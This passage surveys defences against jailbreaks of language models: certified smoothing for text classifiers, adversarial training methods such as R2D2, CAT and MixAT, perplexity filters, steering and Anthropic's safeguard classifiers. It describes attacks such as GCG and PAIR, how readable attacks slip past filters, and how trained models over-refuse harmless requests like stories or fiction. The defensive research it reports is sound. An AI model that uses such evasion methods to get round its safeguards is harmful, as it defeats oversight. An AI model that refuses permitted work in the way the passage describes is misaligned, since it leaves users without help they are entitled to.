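Suppose SAFER replaces each word with a random choice from a list, all lists are the same length, and the lists for a word and any of its synonyms share at least 90% of their entries. If an attacker swaps three words, the random versions of the two texts can be matched so that they are identical at least 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, of the time. The attack can therefore change at most 27.1% of the votes. In general, if p is the correct label's share of the vote on the original text and oᵢ is the overlap for the i-th swapped word, its share on the attacked text is at least

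p − (1 − o₁ × o₂ × … × oₖ)

If p is 85%, the correct label keeps at least 57.9% of the vote after any three swaps, so the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change. If the attacker could swap 20 words, the overlap would fall to 12% and the formula would give no guarantee.

The guarantee covers only the synonyms on the defender's list. An attacker can use a different list or misspell a word, and Wang and colleagues note that defenders usually do not know which substitutes an attacker will use. A certificate also does not show whether the listed synonyms keep the text's meaning.

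The defender has to estimate p by classifying many random versions. In the example, p must be above 77.1% for the guarantee to hold. If 85% of the sampled versions get the correct label, about 370 predictions are enough to show with 99% confidence that p is above that threshold, using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. If only 79.1% do, it takes almost 5,800. In Wang and colleagues' timings, neither SAFER nor DNE took more than three times as long as an ordinary model to make a prediction. The robustness scores in the table above therefore almost certainly do not come from classifiers that made hundreds of predictions for each text.

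Random masking gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on a list of synonyms. If a masked version hides every word the attacker changed, it is identical to the original text with the same words hidden. Suppose a text has 20 words and the defender randomly hides all but two in each version. The chance that three given words are all hidden is 71.6%, so changing those words can affect at most 28.4% of the model's votes across the masked versions. If the correct label gets 90% of the votes on the original text, it keeps at least 61.6%, whatever the attacker puts in place of the three words.

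The clean accuracy of such a classifier depends on how well it can label a text from two words. Leaving more words visible would make labelling easier but would also show the classifier more of the attacker's changes. If the defender left ten of the 20 words visible, the chance of hiding all three changed words would fall to 10.5%, too low to guarantee anything.

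## Adversarial training of chat models

Adversarial training teaches a chat model to keep refusing harmful requests under attack, but it can also make the model refuse harmless requests (over-refusal) and weaken its general ability. Since 2024, researchers have greatly reduced the compute this training needs, mostly by perturbing embeddings instead of searching for attack prompts. Over-refusal remains a problem, and common benchmarks of general ability hardly show it.

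### Searching for attacks during training

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 510 harmful requests and an early method of this kind, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). R2D2 trains a model against GCG, an attack that adds a string of tokens to a request. GCG took 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, producing eight new attacks for each of 500 training updates would take one card 1,333 hours.

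R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacked requests so that it doesn't have to start every search from scratch. For each update, it picks eight of them, improves their attacks for five steps against the current model and trains the model on the results. Every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU hours.

GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from Meta. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, which reword the request. The model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, while a comparable chat model without R2D2 scored 6.5. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that this training could preserve general performance, but later tests with harmless requests contradicted this.

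### A loss with three parts

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, adapted R2D2's loss for a cheaper method called CAT (continuous adversarial training). In simplified notation, CAT minimises the average of

−½ log P(refusal | attacked request) + ½ log P(harmful answer | attacked request) − log P(good answer | ordinary request)

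The first part moves the model towards a refusal and the second moves it away from the harmful answer. The third keeps it useful on ordinary requests, which outnumber harmful ones by seven to one in the training data.

Suppose that, on an attacked request, a model gives the refusal a probability of 20% and the harmful answer 50%. On an ordinary request, it gives the good answer 60%. The first two parts of the loss add up to 0.46 and the third is 0.51, so the total is 0.97. Suppose the model then learns to refuse nearly everything. On the attacked request, it gives the refusal 99% and the harmful answer 1%, and on the ordinary request it gives the good answer 1%. The sum of the first two parts falls to −2.30, so without the third part this model would have a much lower loss. But the third part rises to 4.61, which brings the total to 2.31.

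The second part can fall without limit as the harmful answer becomes less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it tended to dominate training, and that when it fell too far, models stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore nearly switch it off once the harmful answer's log probability falls below −5 (a probability of about 0.7%). They do the same with the first part once the refusal's probability passes about 61%.

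They also propose CAPO, which needs no ordinary data. It measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the refusal, compared with the original model, and subtracts the same measure for the harmful answer. If h is the result, the loss is

(h − 1/(2β))²

With β set to 0.25, the loss is lowest when h is 2 and rises beyond that, so training doesn't reward the model for moving ever further from its original behaviour.

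### Perturbing embeddings and hidden states

CAT and CAPO perturb the embeddings of a harmful request, as PGD does for text classifiers. They take ten gradient steps to find a perturbation that makes one particular harmful answer more likely. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) explains that gradient steps can usually find such a perturbation quickly.

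Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, also perturb hidden states, the vectors a model computes in its intermediate layers. They do this at four layers spread through the network. They expect this to remove harmful behaviour more thoroughly, because later layers represent text more abstractly.

As with text classifiers, robustness has to carry over from perturbed vectors to real text, and it does so unevenly. On Mistral 7B, CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5%, but PAIR's fell only from 90% to 77.5%. On Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, CAPO reduced the success rates of GCG, PAIR and a third attack to zero. Xhonneux and colleagues describe this as 100% robustness, although another attack in their results succeeded on 17.5% of requests. They also tested only 40 requests, so even with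 no successes, the true rate could still be as high as 7%.

Some of the robustness may not require adversarial training at all. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B to refuse harmful requests without perturbing anything:

| Training of Llama 3 8B | MMLU | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | Passes, relative to refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 19.7% | 8.9% | 0 |
| Refusal training alone | 63.9% | 3.9% | 14.3% | 1 |
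| With perturbed embeddings and hidden states | 61.3% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 9 |

Refusal training alone produced most of the gain against GCG, with no loss on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, but it made the model slightly easier to attack with PAIR. However, when Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO's training without perturbations on Gemma 2B, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points, or one request out of 40. The two teams used different models, data and losses, so it is unclear how much robustness to expect from refusal training alone.

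### Combining rewordings with perturbations

*MixAT* (2025) tests these methods against a wider range of attacks and reports the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds. This share is a better guide to robustness than an average across attacks, because an attacker can try several and needs only one to work. Against CAT on Llama 3 8B, GCG succeeded on 7.5% of requests, but at least one attack succeeded on 82.5%.

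The paper's method, also called MixAT, rewords about half of the harmful requests used in training and then perturbs the embeddings of the result. Training therefore covers the region around each rewording as well as around the original request. On Llama 3 8B, at least one attack succeeded on 25% of requests after this training. The figure was 37.5% when the researchers alternated between rewordings and perturbations instead of combining them, and 52.5% when they prepared all the attacks in advance on the original model. Much of the benefit therefore comes from attacking the model as it changes, which is also why adversarial training takes so much compute.

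### How much computation the newer methods save

The size of the saving in compute depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. Xhonneux and colleagues counted forward and backward passes and timed single updates. Sheshadri and colleagues counted passes and GPU hours for their latent training. *MixAT* lists the hardware and running time for each method.

| Method and unit | R2D2 | Newer method | Ratio |
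|---|---|---|---|
| CAT, passes for one attack | 2,570 | 20 | 129 |
| CAT, passes for the whole run | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 708 |
| CAPO, passes for the whole run | 165,632,000 | 552,960 | 300 |
| CAT, seconds per update | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 490 |
| Latent training, passes relative to refusal training | 6,558 | 9 | 729 |
| Latent training, GPU hours | – | – | about 36 |
| CAT, GPU hours | 128 | 13.3 | 9.6 |
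| MixAT, GPU hours | 128 | 8 | 16 |

CAT uses roughly 10 to 40 times fewer GPU hours than R2D2, a far smaller reduction than the 700-fold drop in the number of passes. One reason is that half of CAT's passes are backward passes, which typically take about twice as much computation as forward passes, while more than 99% of R2D2's are forward passes.

The pass counts also seem to be for a longer run of R2D2 than the published one. Xhonneux and colleagues assume 2,000 updates with 32 harmful requests in each, but Mazeika and colleagues describe 500 updates with eight in each. At 1,567.8 seconds per update, 2,000 updates would take 871 GPU hours, nearly seven times the 128 that Mazeika and colleagues report.

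Even a small amount of prompt search makes training much more expensive. When *MixAT* used GCG on a tenth of the training requests, the estimated cost of training Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, rose from $10.60 to $80.20. The share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded fell from 15% to 7.5%, a difference of only three requests out of 40.

### What multiple-choice tests hide

Evaluators usually run MMLU without the model's chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that a model can therefore refuse most requests in conversation and still score well on MMLU. ARC, a set of science questions, reveals refusals even less, because evaluators only compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers.

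To check for this, they wrote 40 harmless commands in the same grammatical style as HarmBench's harmful requests. In their tests, the R2D2 model scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly above Zephyr's 60.3%, but answered only 42.5% of the harmless commands. It refused "Tell me a story" but told one when they asked politely, so it had apparently learned to refuse a style of sentence as well as harmful content.

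Running MMLU with the chat template shows only a small part of the problem. Zephyr refused none of the 5,700 questions, the CAT model refused 217 and the R2D2 model refused 308, or 5.4%. Exam questions seldom look like the harmful commands used in training, so they rarely trigger a refusal.

*MixAT* also uses XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that sound alarming. The table gives the paper's results in per cent, with MT-Bench scores rescaled to 100.

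| Model and training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Refuses XSTest requests | GCG succeeds | At least one attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 56.2 | 61.4 | 1.2 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| with R2D2 | 56.1 | 50.2 | 66.4 | 0.0 | 77.5 |
| with CAT | 54.8 | 55.5 | 49.2 | 5.0 | 70.0 |
| with latent training | 55.4 | 62.1 | 6.8 | 45.0 | 97.5 |
| with MixAT | 55.8 | 54.3 | 26.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.8 | 73.3 | 2.0 | 47.5 | 90.0 |
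| with CAT | 58.0 | 65.7 | 51.6 | 7.5 | 82.5 |
| with latent training | 58.3 | 67.3 | 36.4 | 0.0 | 40.0 |
| with MixAT | 59.1 | 55.6 | 60.0 | 22.5 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 77.7 | 85.3 | 0.8 | 70.0 | 100.0 |
| with CAT | 76.5 | 71.8 | 47.6 | 5.0 | 92.5 |
| with MixAT | 75.6 | 62.3 | 59.6 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.1 | 85.4 | 1.2 | 70.0 | 100.0 |
| with CAT | 79.7 | 72.4 | 58.0 | 12.5 | 82.5 |
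| with MixAT | 80.7 | 70.3 | 52.8 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

R2D2 lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by 0.1 points but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 1.2% to 66.4%. MixAT lowered Qwen2.5 32B's score by 0.4 points, but the model refused more than half of the XSTest requests. No method in the table lowered MMLU by more than 2.8 points, while refusals rose by 25 to 65 points in every case except latent training on Zephyr, which hardly protected the model. Scores fell more on MT-Bench, which does use the chat template, including a 23-point drop for MixAT on Qwen2.5 14B.

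XSTest overstates the refusals most users would notice, because its requests were written to resemble harmful ones. After MixAT training, Qwen2.5 32B still answered 90% of the 40 harmless commands. But people who ask about medicines, computer security or crime fiction may be refused much more often than that figure suggests.

These results supersede the claims of 2024. R2D2 and CAT still resist GCG, but other attacks succeed on most requests. MixAT is clearly more robust, and on Zephyr it also refuses fewer harmless requests than CAT. The MixAT paper's claim to the best trade-off between robustness and usefulness doesn't hold for every model. On Llama 3 8B, latent training leaves the model vulnerable on 40% of requests, compared with 25% for MixAT. But the model refuses 36.4% of XSTest requests with latent training and 60% with MixAT, so an engineer could reasonably prefer either method.

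Small samples and differences in testing also make the attack figures uncertain. *MixAT* reports that PAIR succeeded against the published R2D2 model on 7.5% of requests, while Xhonneux and colleagues report 60% in their table and 40% in their text. *MixAT* also gives two figures for its main result on Zephyr, 12.5% in the text and 15% in the table.

#### Adjusting the balance after training

MixAT trains a LoRA adapter, so an engineer can adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness after training by multiplying the adapter by a factor λ. Normally λ is 1, and setting it to 0 restores the original model. In tests on Zephyr, values between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness, while values above 1 caused heavy over-refusal. Scaling the adapter makes it easy to try several settings, but it doesn't remove the trade-off.

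### How evaluators count refusals

The measured rate of over-refusal depends on which requests are tested. *CHASE* (2026) breaks down XSTest results for a model trained against automatically generated attacks. The model answered more than 60% of factual requests, but refused more than 70% of requests that used figurative language, asked about fictional characters' privacy or described games and stories. Its developers defend this pattern on the grounds that attackers often use fiction and role-play. But the model could be nearly useless to a novelist, and an average over all categories would hide this.

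*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses 50 XSTest requests and 1,000 from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. If a model answered 40% of the XSTest requests and 99% of the Alpaca ones, pooling the two sets would give an overall answer rate of 96%, so the scores need to stay separate.

Evaluators also disagree about what counts as a refusal. Sheshadri and colleagues searched the answers for typical refusal phrases and found that Llama 3 8B still answered 99.8% of harmless requests after their training. *MixAT* reports that a published Llama 3 model with latent training answered only 63.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest. Most of the difference is probably because XSTest's requests are harder, but a phrase search can also miss polite evasions. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) sorts answers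 into direct refusals, indirect refusals and direct answers, and counts both kinds of refusal.

### Model size and training compute

Larger models are not reliably more robust. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, mostly on classifiers built from language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within six families of chat models.

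Each query to a larger model takes more computation, so attacking it does too. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures attacks on chat models by the computation they use, and finds that larger models require more computation to attack but are not correspondingly more robust. An attacker with enough hardware may therefore do as well against a large model as against a small one.

Adversarial training had a more consistent effect. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, five rounds of it reduced GCG's success rate on several classification tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved. This fits the theory of the trade-off, because a string added to the end of a text leaves the original words intact, so the correct label rarely changes. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples but more computation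 to reach a given level of robustness.

They then compared the computation that attackers and defenders need. For every model size, when a defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much to keep the same success rate. For example, if the attacker's computation grew with the square root of the defender's, a defender who used four times as much would force the attacker to use only twice as much. The balance improved for the defender as models grew, and if that continued, attacking very large models would eventually take more computation than defending them.

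That forecast extends a trend from spam classifiers to much larger models, so it is weak evidence about chat models. It also assumes that the defender trains against the right attack. Larger models were better than small ones at resisting strings inserted slightly before the end of the text, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning. However, Howe and colleagues trained against GCG, and note that perturbing hidden states instead, which takes less compute, could shift the balance towards the defender.

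### Methods published in 2026

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) argues that adversarially trained models still fail on simple rewordings because their training data cover too few of the ways to make a harmful request. Raghunathan and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the loss of accuracy in image models. Hu and colleagues' method, DAT, uses a second language model to generate 1,600 varied prompts, then perturbs their embeddings as CAT does. They report considerably higher robustness than with earlier methods.

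They also prove that, if the loss never exceeds M in size and the generated prompts differ from real ones by at most ε on average, the expected loss on generated prompts is within 2Mε of the expected loss on real ones. For example, with M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the gap is at most 0.2. This bound offers limited reassurance in practice because nobody knows ε for real harmful requests, and because the loss that DAT uses has no fixed limit, since the logarithm of a probability can be arbitrarily far below zero.

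To keep the model useful, DAT penalises changes in its output probabilities on ordinary conversations instead of training it on good answers. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that the penalty generally worked better, but the retrained Zephyr models in *MixAT* suggest that it can also weaken the defence. After latent training with the penalty, the model refused 6.8% of XSTest requests, but at least one attack succeeded on 97.5% of harmful requests. When latent training used good answers instead, the figures were 61.6% and 52.5%.

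Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*. Their method, WARDEN, leaves the attacks unchanged but gives more weight to those that do the most damage. It replaces the average loss with

T · log(average of exp(loss / T))

where T controls how strongly training concentrates on the worst cases. If two attacked requests have losses of 1 and 3, the second gets 88% of the weight when T is 1 and 55% when T is 10. WARDEN adjusts T during training, at a computational cost similar to that of the method it modifies.

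On Mistral 7B, adding WARDEN to CAPO reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 44.1% to 20.6%. The gains were smaller for methods that were already robust. With MixAT on Llama 3 8B, the rate fell from 3.1% to 1.25%, or from five successes to two in 160 attempts. One version of WARDEN with CAT reduced the rate on Llama 3 8B to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of the harmless commands.

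The usefulness score in these experiments is the average of four results, three from multiple-choice tests and one from the 40 harmless commands. For MixAT on Llama 3 8B, WARDEN raised this score from 80.7% to 83.2%. But the multiple-choice tests, which make up three-quarters of the score, barely measure over-refusal, and the harmless commands are easier than XSTest's requests. MixAT without WARDEN already refused 60% of XSTest requests on this model, and the higher usefulness score does not show whether WARDEN made over-refusal better or worse.

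## Defences for chat models without adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a chat model harder to attack, but the most robust versions also refuse many harmless requests. Engineers can instead leave the model's weights unchanged and screen its prompts, adjust its hidden states, check its answers or let it reason for longer.

| Defence | How it works | Main harm to ordinary use | Added computation |
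|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Rejects prompts with improbable wording | Rejects unusual but harmless prompts | One pass over the prompt |
| Paraphrasing | Has a model rewrite the prompt | Can lose details | Writing a second prompt |
| Voting | Answers several altered copies of the prompt | Alterations can spoil the task | One answer per copy |
| Steering | Adds vectors to hidden states | Less accurate answers | Almost none |
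| Safeguard classifiers | Block or reroute suspicious conversations | False alarms on sensitive subjects | About 1% to 24% in Anthropic's systems |
| Longer reasoning | Gives the model more time before it answers | Delay | Grows with the length of the reasoning |

Developers' own test results can be far too favourable. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences with attacks tailored to each, and most failed more than 90% of the time.

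### Filters, paraphrasing and voting

The first defences of this kind took advantage of the fact that automated attacks often produced gibberish. A filter can recognise gibberish by its perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. If a prompt has 20 tokens with a probability of 10% each, its perplexity is 10. Adding 20 meaningless tokens with a probability of 0.01% each raises the perplexity of the whole prompt to 316. A windowed filter measures the perplexity of short stretches separately, so it would get 10,000 for the added part.

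*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain et al., 2023) reports that both kinds of filter caught every prompt produced by an automated attack, but also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, a filter with that error rate would stop about 100 harmless prompts for every attack it caught.

The filters were also much weaker against attackers who knew about them. When Jain and colleagues made the attack favour probable wording, it got past the plain filter almost every time and the windowed filter 20% of the time. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise found that a perplexity filter worked very well on unreadable attacks but poorly on readable ones. Code, web addresses and mathematics can also cause false alarms because their perplexity is naturally high.

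Howe and colleagues found that the attack raised the highest perplexity in only two of the 21 attacked texts they examined. Perplexity varied so much between texts that any threshold would have produced many false alarms or missed many attacks. They concluded that a perplexity filter is impractical by itself but may be useful alongside other defences.

Paraphrasing rewords the prompt before passing it to the chat model, which may stop attacks that depend on exact wording. Like the rewriting defences for text classifiers, it is weak against readable attacks, because a faithful paraphrase keeps their meaning. It can also drop details that an ordinary user needs, such as the exact text of a program.

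SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, applies random smoothing to prompts. It changes random characters in several copies of a prompt, runs the model on each and follows the majority. If an attack works on 30% of altered copies and the copies behave independently, a vote over 11 copies reduces its success rate to 7.8%. But if the attack works on 70% of altered copies, the vote raises its success rate to 92.2%, so voting helps only against attacks that small changes usually break. Running 11 copies also takes about eleven times as much computation, and changing a character in a sum or a line of code can change the correct answer.

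### Steering hidden states

Steering is the closest counterpart in chat models to a training-free transformation of embeddings. An engineer finds a direction in the model's hidden states that corresponds to a behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, and adds a vector in that direction to the hidden states whenever the model runs. PURE removes a direction instead and needs fine-tuning. It hardly helped the decoder Qwen2.5-0.5B.

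Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, made their steering vectors as follows:

1. Collect 128 pairs of texts, one showing the wanted behaviour and the other its opposite.
2. Run the model on both texts and subtract one set of hidden states from the other at each layer.
3. Find the top principal component of these differences and scale it to length 1.
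4. Multiply it by a chosen number r, the steering strength, and add the result to the hidden states at that layer.

Steering takes almost no computation. Wolf and colleagues added their harmlessness vectors at nine layers of Llama 2 13B, whose hidden states have 5,120 numbers each. This takes about 46,000 additions per token, compared with roughly 26 billion operations for the model itself.

#### The linear gain and the quadratic loss

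Wolf and colleagues analyse how steering changes two quantities. The behaviour score B is the probability of a wanted answer minus the probability of an unwanted one, so it runs from −1 to 1. Helpfulness is the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. They make three assumptions:

1. The change in the model's last hidden state is proportional to r.
2. For a question about the behaviour, this change favours every wanted answer over every unwanted one by at least a fixed margin.
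3. For an unrelated question, the change acts as random noise on the scores (logits) of the most probable answers.

The first two assumptions give a lower bound on the behaviour score:

B(r) ≥ tanh(k·r + arctanh(B₀))

B₀ is the score without steering, and k depends on the model and the margin. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and is close to a straight line in the middle of its range. The bound is easier to read as odds: each unit of r multiplies the odds of a wanted answer by at least e²ᵏ. (The published theorem gives a value for k twice as large as the one its proof reaches, which changes the scale of the curve but not its shape.)

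The first and third assumptions give an upper bound on helpfulness:

P(r) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)·a·(1 + c²r²/2)]

P₀ is the probability of a correct answer without steering, c measures the strength of the noise, and a is at most one half. The bound holds with probability 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of likely answers considered, so for ten answers it holds 80% of the time.

The loss is quadratic because the noise raises the logits of some wrong answers and lowers those of others. Suppose steering raises one wrong answer's logit by x, relative to the correct answer's, and lowers another's by x. If the two answers were equally likely before steering, their combined probability relative to the correct answer's is multiplied by (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2. When x is small, this is about 1 + x²/2, because the terms proportional to x cancel.

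Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 25% of the time, and k is 0.5, so each unit of r multiplies the odds of refusal by e, or about 2.72. On an unrelated question, the model gives the correct answer 80% of the time and each of two wrong answers 10% of the time. Let x be 0.5r.

| Steering strength r | Refuses the harmful request | Answers the unrelated question correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 80.0% |
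| 1 | 47.5% | 78.0% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| 3 | 87.0% | 63.0% |
| 4 | 94.8% | 51.5% |
| 5 | 98.0% | 39.5% |

The first unit of steering strength raises refusal by 22.5 points and lowers accuracy by 2. The fourth raises refusal by 7.8 points and lowers accuracy by 11.4. An engineer who valued a point of each equally would therefore stop at a strength of about 3.

The favourable start depends on the model already having some tendency to refuse. If an attack lowers the chance of refusal to 0.1%, steering needs a strength of 6.9 to raise it to 50%, and accuracy on the unrelated question is then about 20%. With k at 3 instead of 0.5, a strength of about 1.2 would be enough, and accuracy would fall by less than 3 points. Whether steering is worthwhile therefore depends on how k compares with c, which an engineer has to measure for each model and behaviour.

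#### What the bounds leave open

The bound on helpfulness shows that strong steering must do harm, but the evidence that mild steering does little damage has to come from experiments. The bound is an upper limit, so true accuracy may fall faster, and it is loose when r is small. In the numerical case, with a at its maximum of one half, the bound without steering is 88.9%, although true accuracy is 80%. The bound doesn't fall below 80% until r reaches about 2.8.

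Wolf and colleagues also derive a guarantee from the first bound that, for any attack, a strong enough vector produces the wanted behaviour. They contrast this with protective prompts, which a long enough attack can undo, according to their earlier work. But the guarantee requires the second assumption to hold for the attacked prompt. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for prompts on which the vector no longer separates refusals from harmful answers.

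An appendix relaxes this assumption, allowing the vector to favour a few unwanted answers as long as these have a low probability. The bound then holds only up to a certain steering strength, because stronger steering could make those unwanted answers likely. If the vector doesn't perfectly separate wanted from unwanted answers, an engineer can't simply raise the steering strength r until every attack fails.

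#### Experiments and later tests

Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B, a model without safety training, towards refusing harmful requests and rejecting racist statements. They steered the chat version in the opposite direction. The behaviour scores followed the predicted curve, with fitted values of k between 0.5 and 3. A steering strength of 2.5 was enough to change the sign of the score for every behaviour.

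They measured helpfulness with MMLU questions on international law, medical genetics and computer science. The probability of a correct answer was highest near zero steering and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction, with c between 0.33 and 0.66. They describe the loss at a steering strength of 2.5 as not too great. In the numerical example above, that range of c would mean losing between 5 and 20 points, which many users would notice. The chat model's programming scores followed a similar curve. With very strong steering, accuracy on the four-choice questions approached 25%, the accuracy of random guessing.

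Their checks supported the first and third assumptions for moderate steering. The second has weaker support, because they measured the distance between the centres of the wanted and unwanted answers, whereas the theorem requires a margin between every pair. Estimates of k based on this distance were 0.1 to 0.4, which is also lower than the fitted values.

These experiments used harmful requests with no attack applied, so the results show that steering changes behaviour but not that it withstands attacks. The main helpfulness test could also miss over-refusal, because it compared only the probabilities of answers A to D.

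Wolf and colleagues use representation engineering, a method that Zou and colleagues introduced. They report that in Zou and colleagues' study, the method reduced the success rate of attacks from 50% to less than 15%, with some loss of helpfulness. Anthropic saw a similar pattern of gains and losses when it steered Claude 3 Sonnet to reduce social bias.

Steering only when a prompt looks suspicious can avoid much of the loss. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) describes a method that compares a prompt's hidden states with a stored pattern and adds the refusal vector only if the two are similar enough. InferAligner, also from 2024, steers only on inputs it classifies as harmful. Wolf and colleagues report that it reduced jailbreak success to below 1%, compared with more than 10% for supervised fine-tuning and more than 30% for protective prompts.

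If steering at a strength of 3 lowers accuracy by 17 points, as in the numerical case, and the detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless prompts, average accuracy falls by only 0.34 points. But, as with MC2F, an attack that evades the detector reaches an unprotected model.

Wolf and colleagues expect fine-tuning to preserve helpfulness better than steering, because fine-tuning makes many small changes that training can balance against each other, while steering makes one large change in a single direction. But an engineer can adjust the strength of steering at any time without retraining the model.

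### Safeguard classifiers

A safeguard classifier is a separate model that checks a conversation and stops it if the content looks harmful. The chat model doesn't have to change, and most users never see the classifier intervene. Anthropic has published detailed figures on the drawbacks of this approach.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced Anthropic's system, which applied one classifier to the user's prompts and another to the chat model's answers. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, mainly to prevent help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate on a sample of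 5,000 user conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

#### Reducing the cost

The first system missed some attacks because it classified prompts and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that assesses each answer together with its prompt. Red-teamers, people paid to attack the system, then found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt, but the new classifier used 50% more computation than the pair it replaced.

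A two-stage cascade reduced this overhead. A small classifier checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to refuse. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because each one only leads to a second check.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. As the chat model writes, the probe multiplies the model's hidden states by a set of trained weights and adds up the results to get a harmfulness score. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average this score over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. The chat model has already computed the hidden states, so the probe adds very little computation. In their example, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

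Using the probe as the first stage cuts average computation to roughly an eighth of what the original cascade used. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of computation per conversation, the small one uses about a third of a unit. The original cascade ran the small classifier on every conversation and sent about 10% of them to the large one, for an average of 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units. The probe uses almost no computation and sends 5.5% of conversations on, for an average of about 0.055 units. Anthropic puts the total extra computation at about 1% when the system protects Claude Opus 4.

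| System | Computation, relative to the first row | Serious vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming attempts | Refusals in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and large classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

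Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The table's comparison is probably fairer: Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design refused 0.073% of requests, so the drop is about a third. The final version also refuses slightly more than the two systems before it, so most of the progress is in reducing computation.

The gain in robustness is also less certain than the vulnerability rates suggest. If the final system were no more robust than the first one in the table, red-teamers would have found an average of about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. In more than 1,700 hours, no red-teamer found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. Red-teamers in the paid programme had not found one for the two-stage cascade either,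 but experts working outside the programme later did, with much effort and automated tools.

These systems avoid adversarial training of the chat model, but their classifiers still learn from attacks to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on attacks by red-teamers whose work they had kept out of training, which implies that they trained it on attacks by others.

*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) hypothesises that no safeguard can minimise risk while fully preserving a model's usefulness and ease of use. Anthropic's results don't refute this, but they show that its first system was well short of any such limit, since the later one reduced risk, refusals and computation together.

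#### False alarms on sensitive subjects

A system that refuses 0.05% of all requests could still refuse a biologist's requests often, because most people never ask about pathogens or toxic chemicals. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

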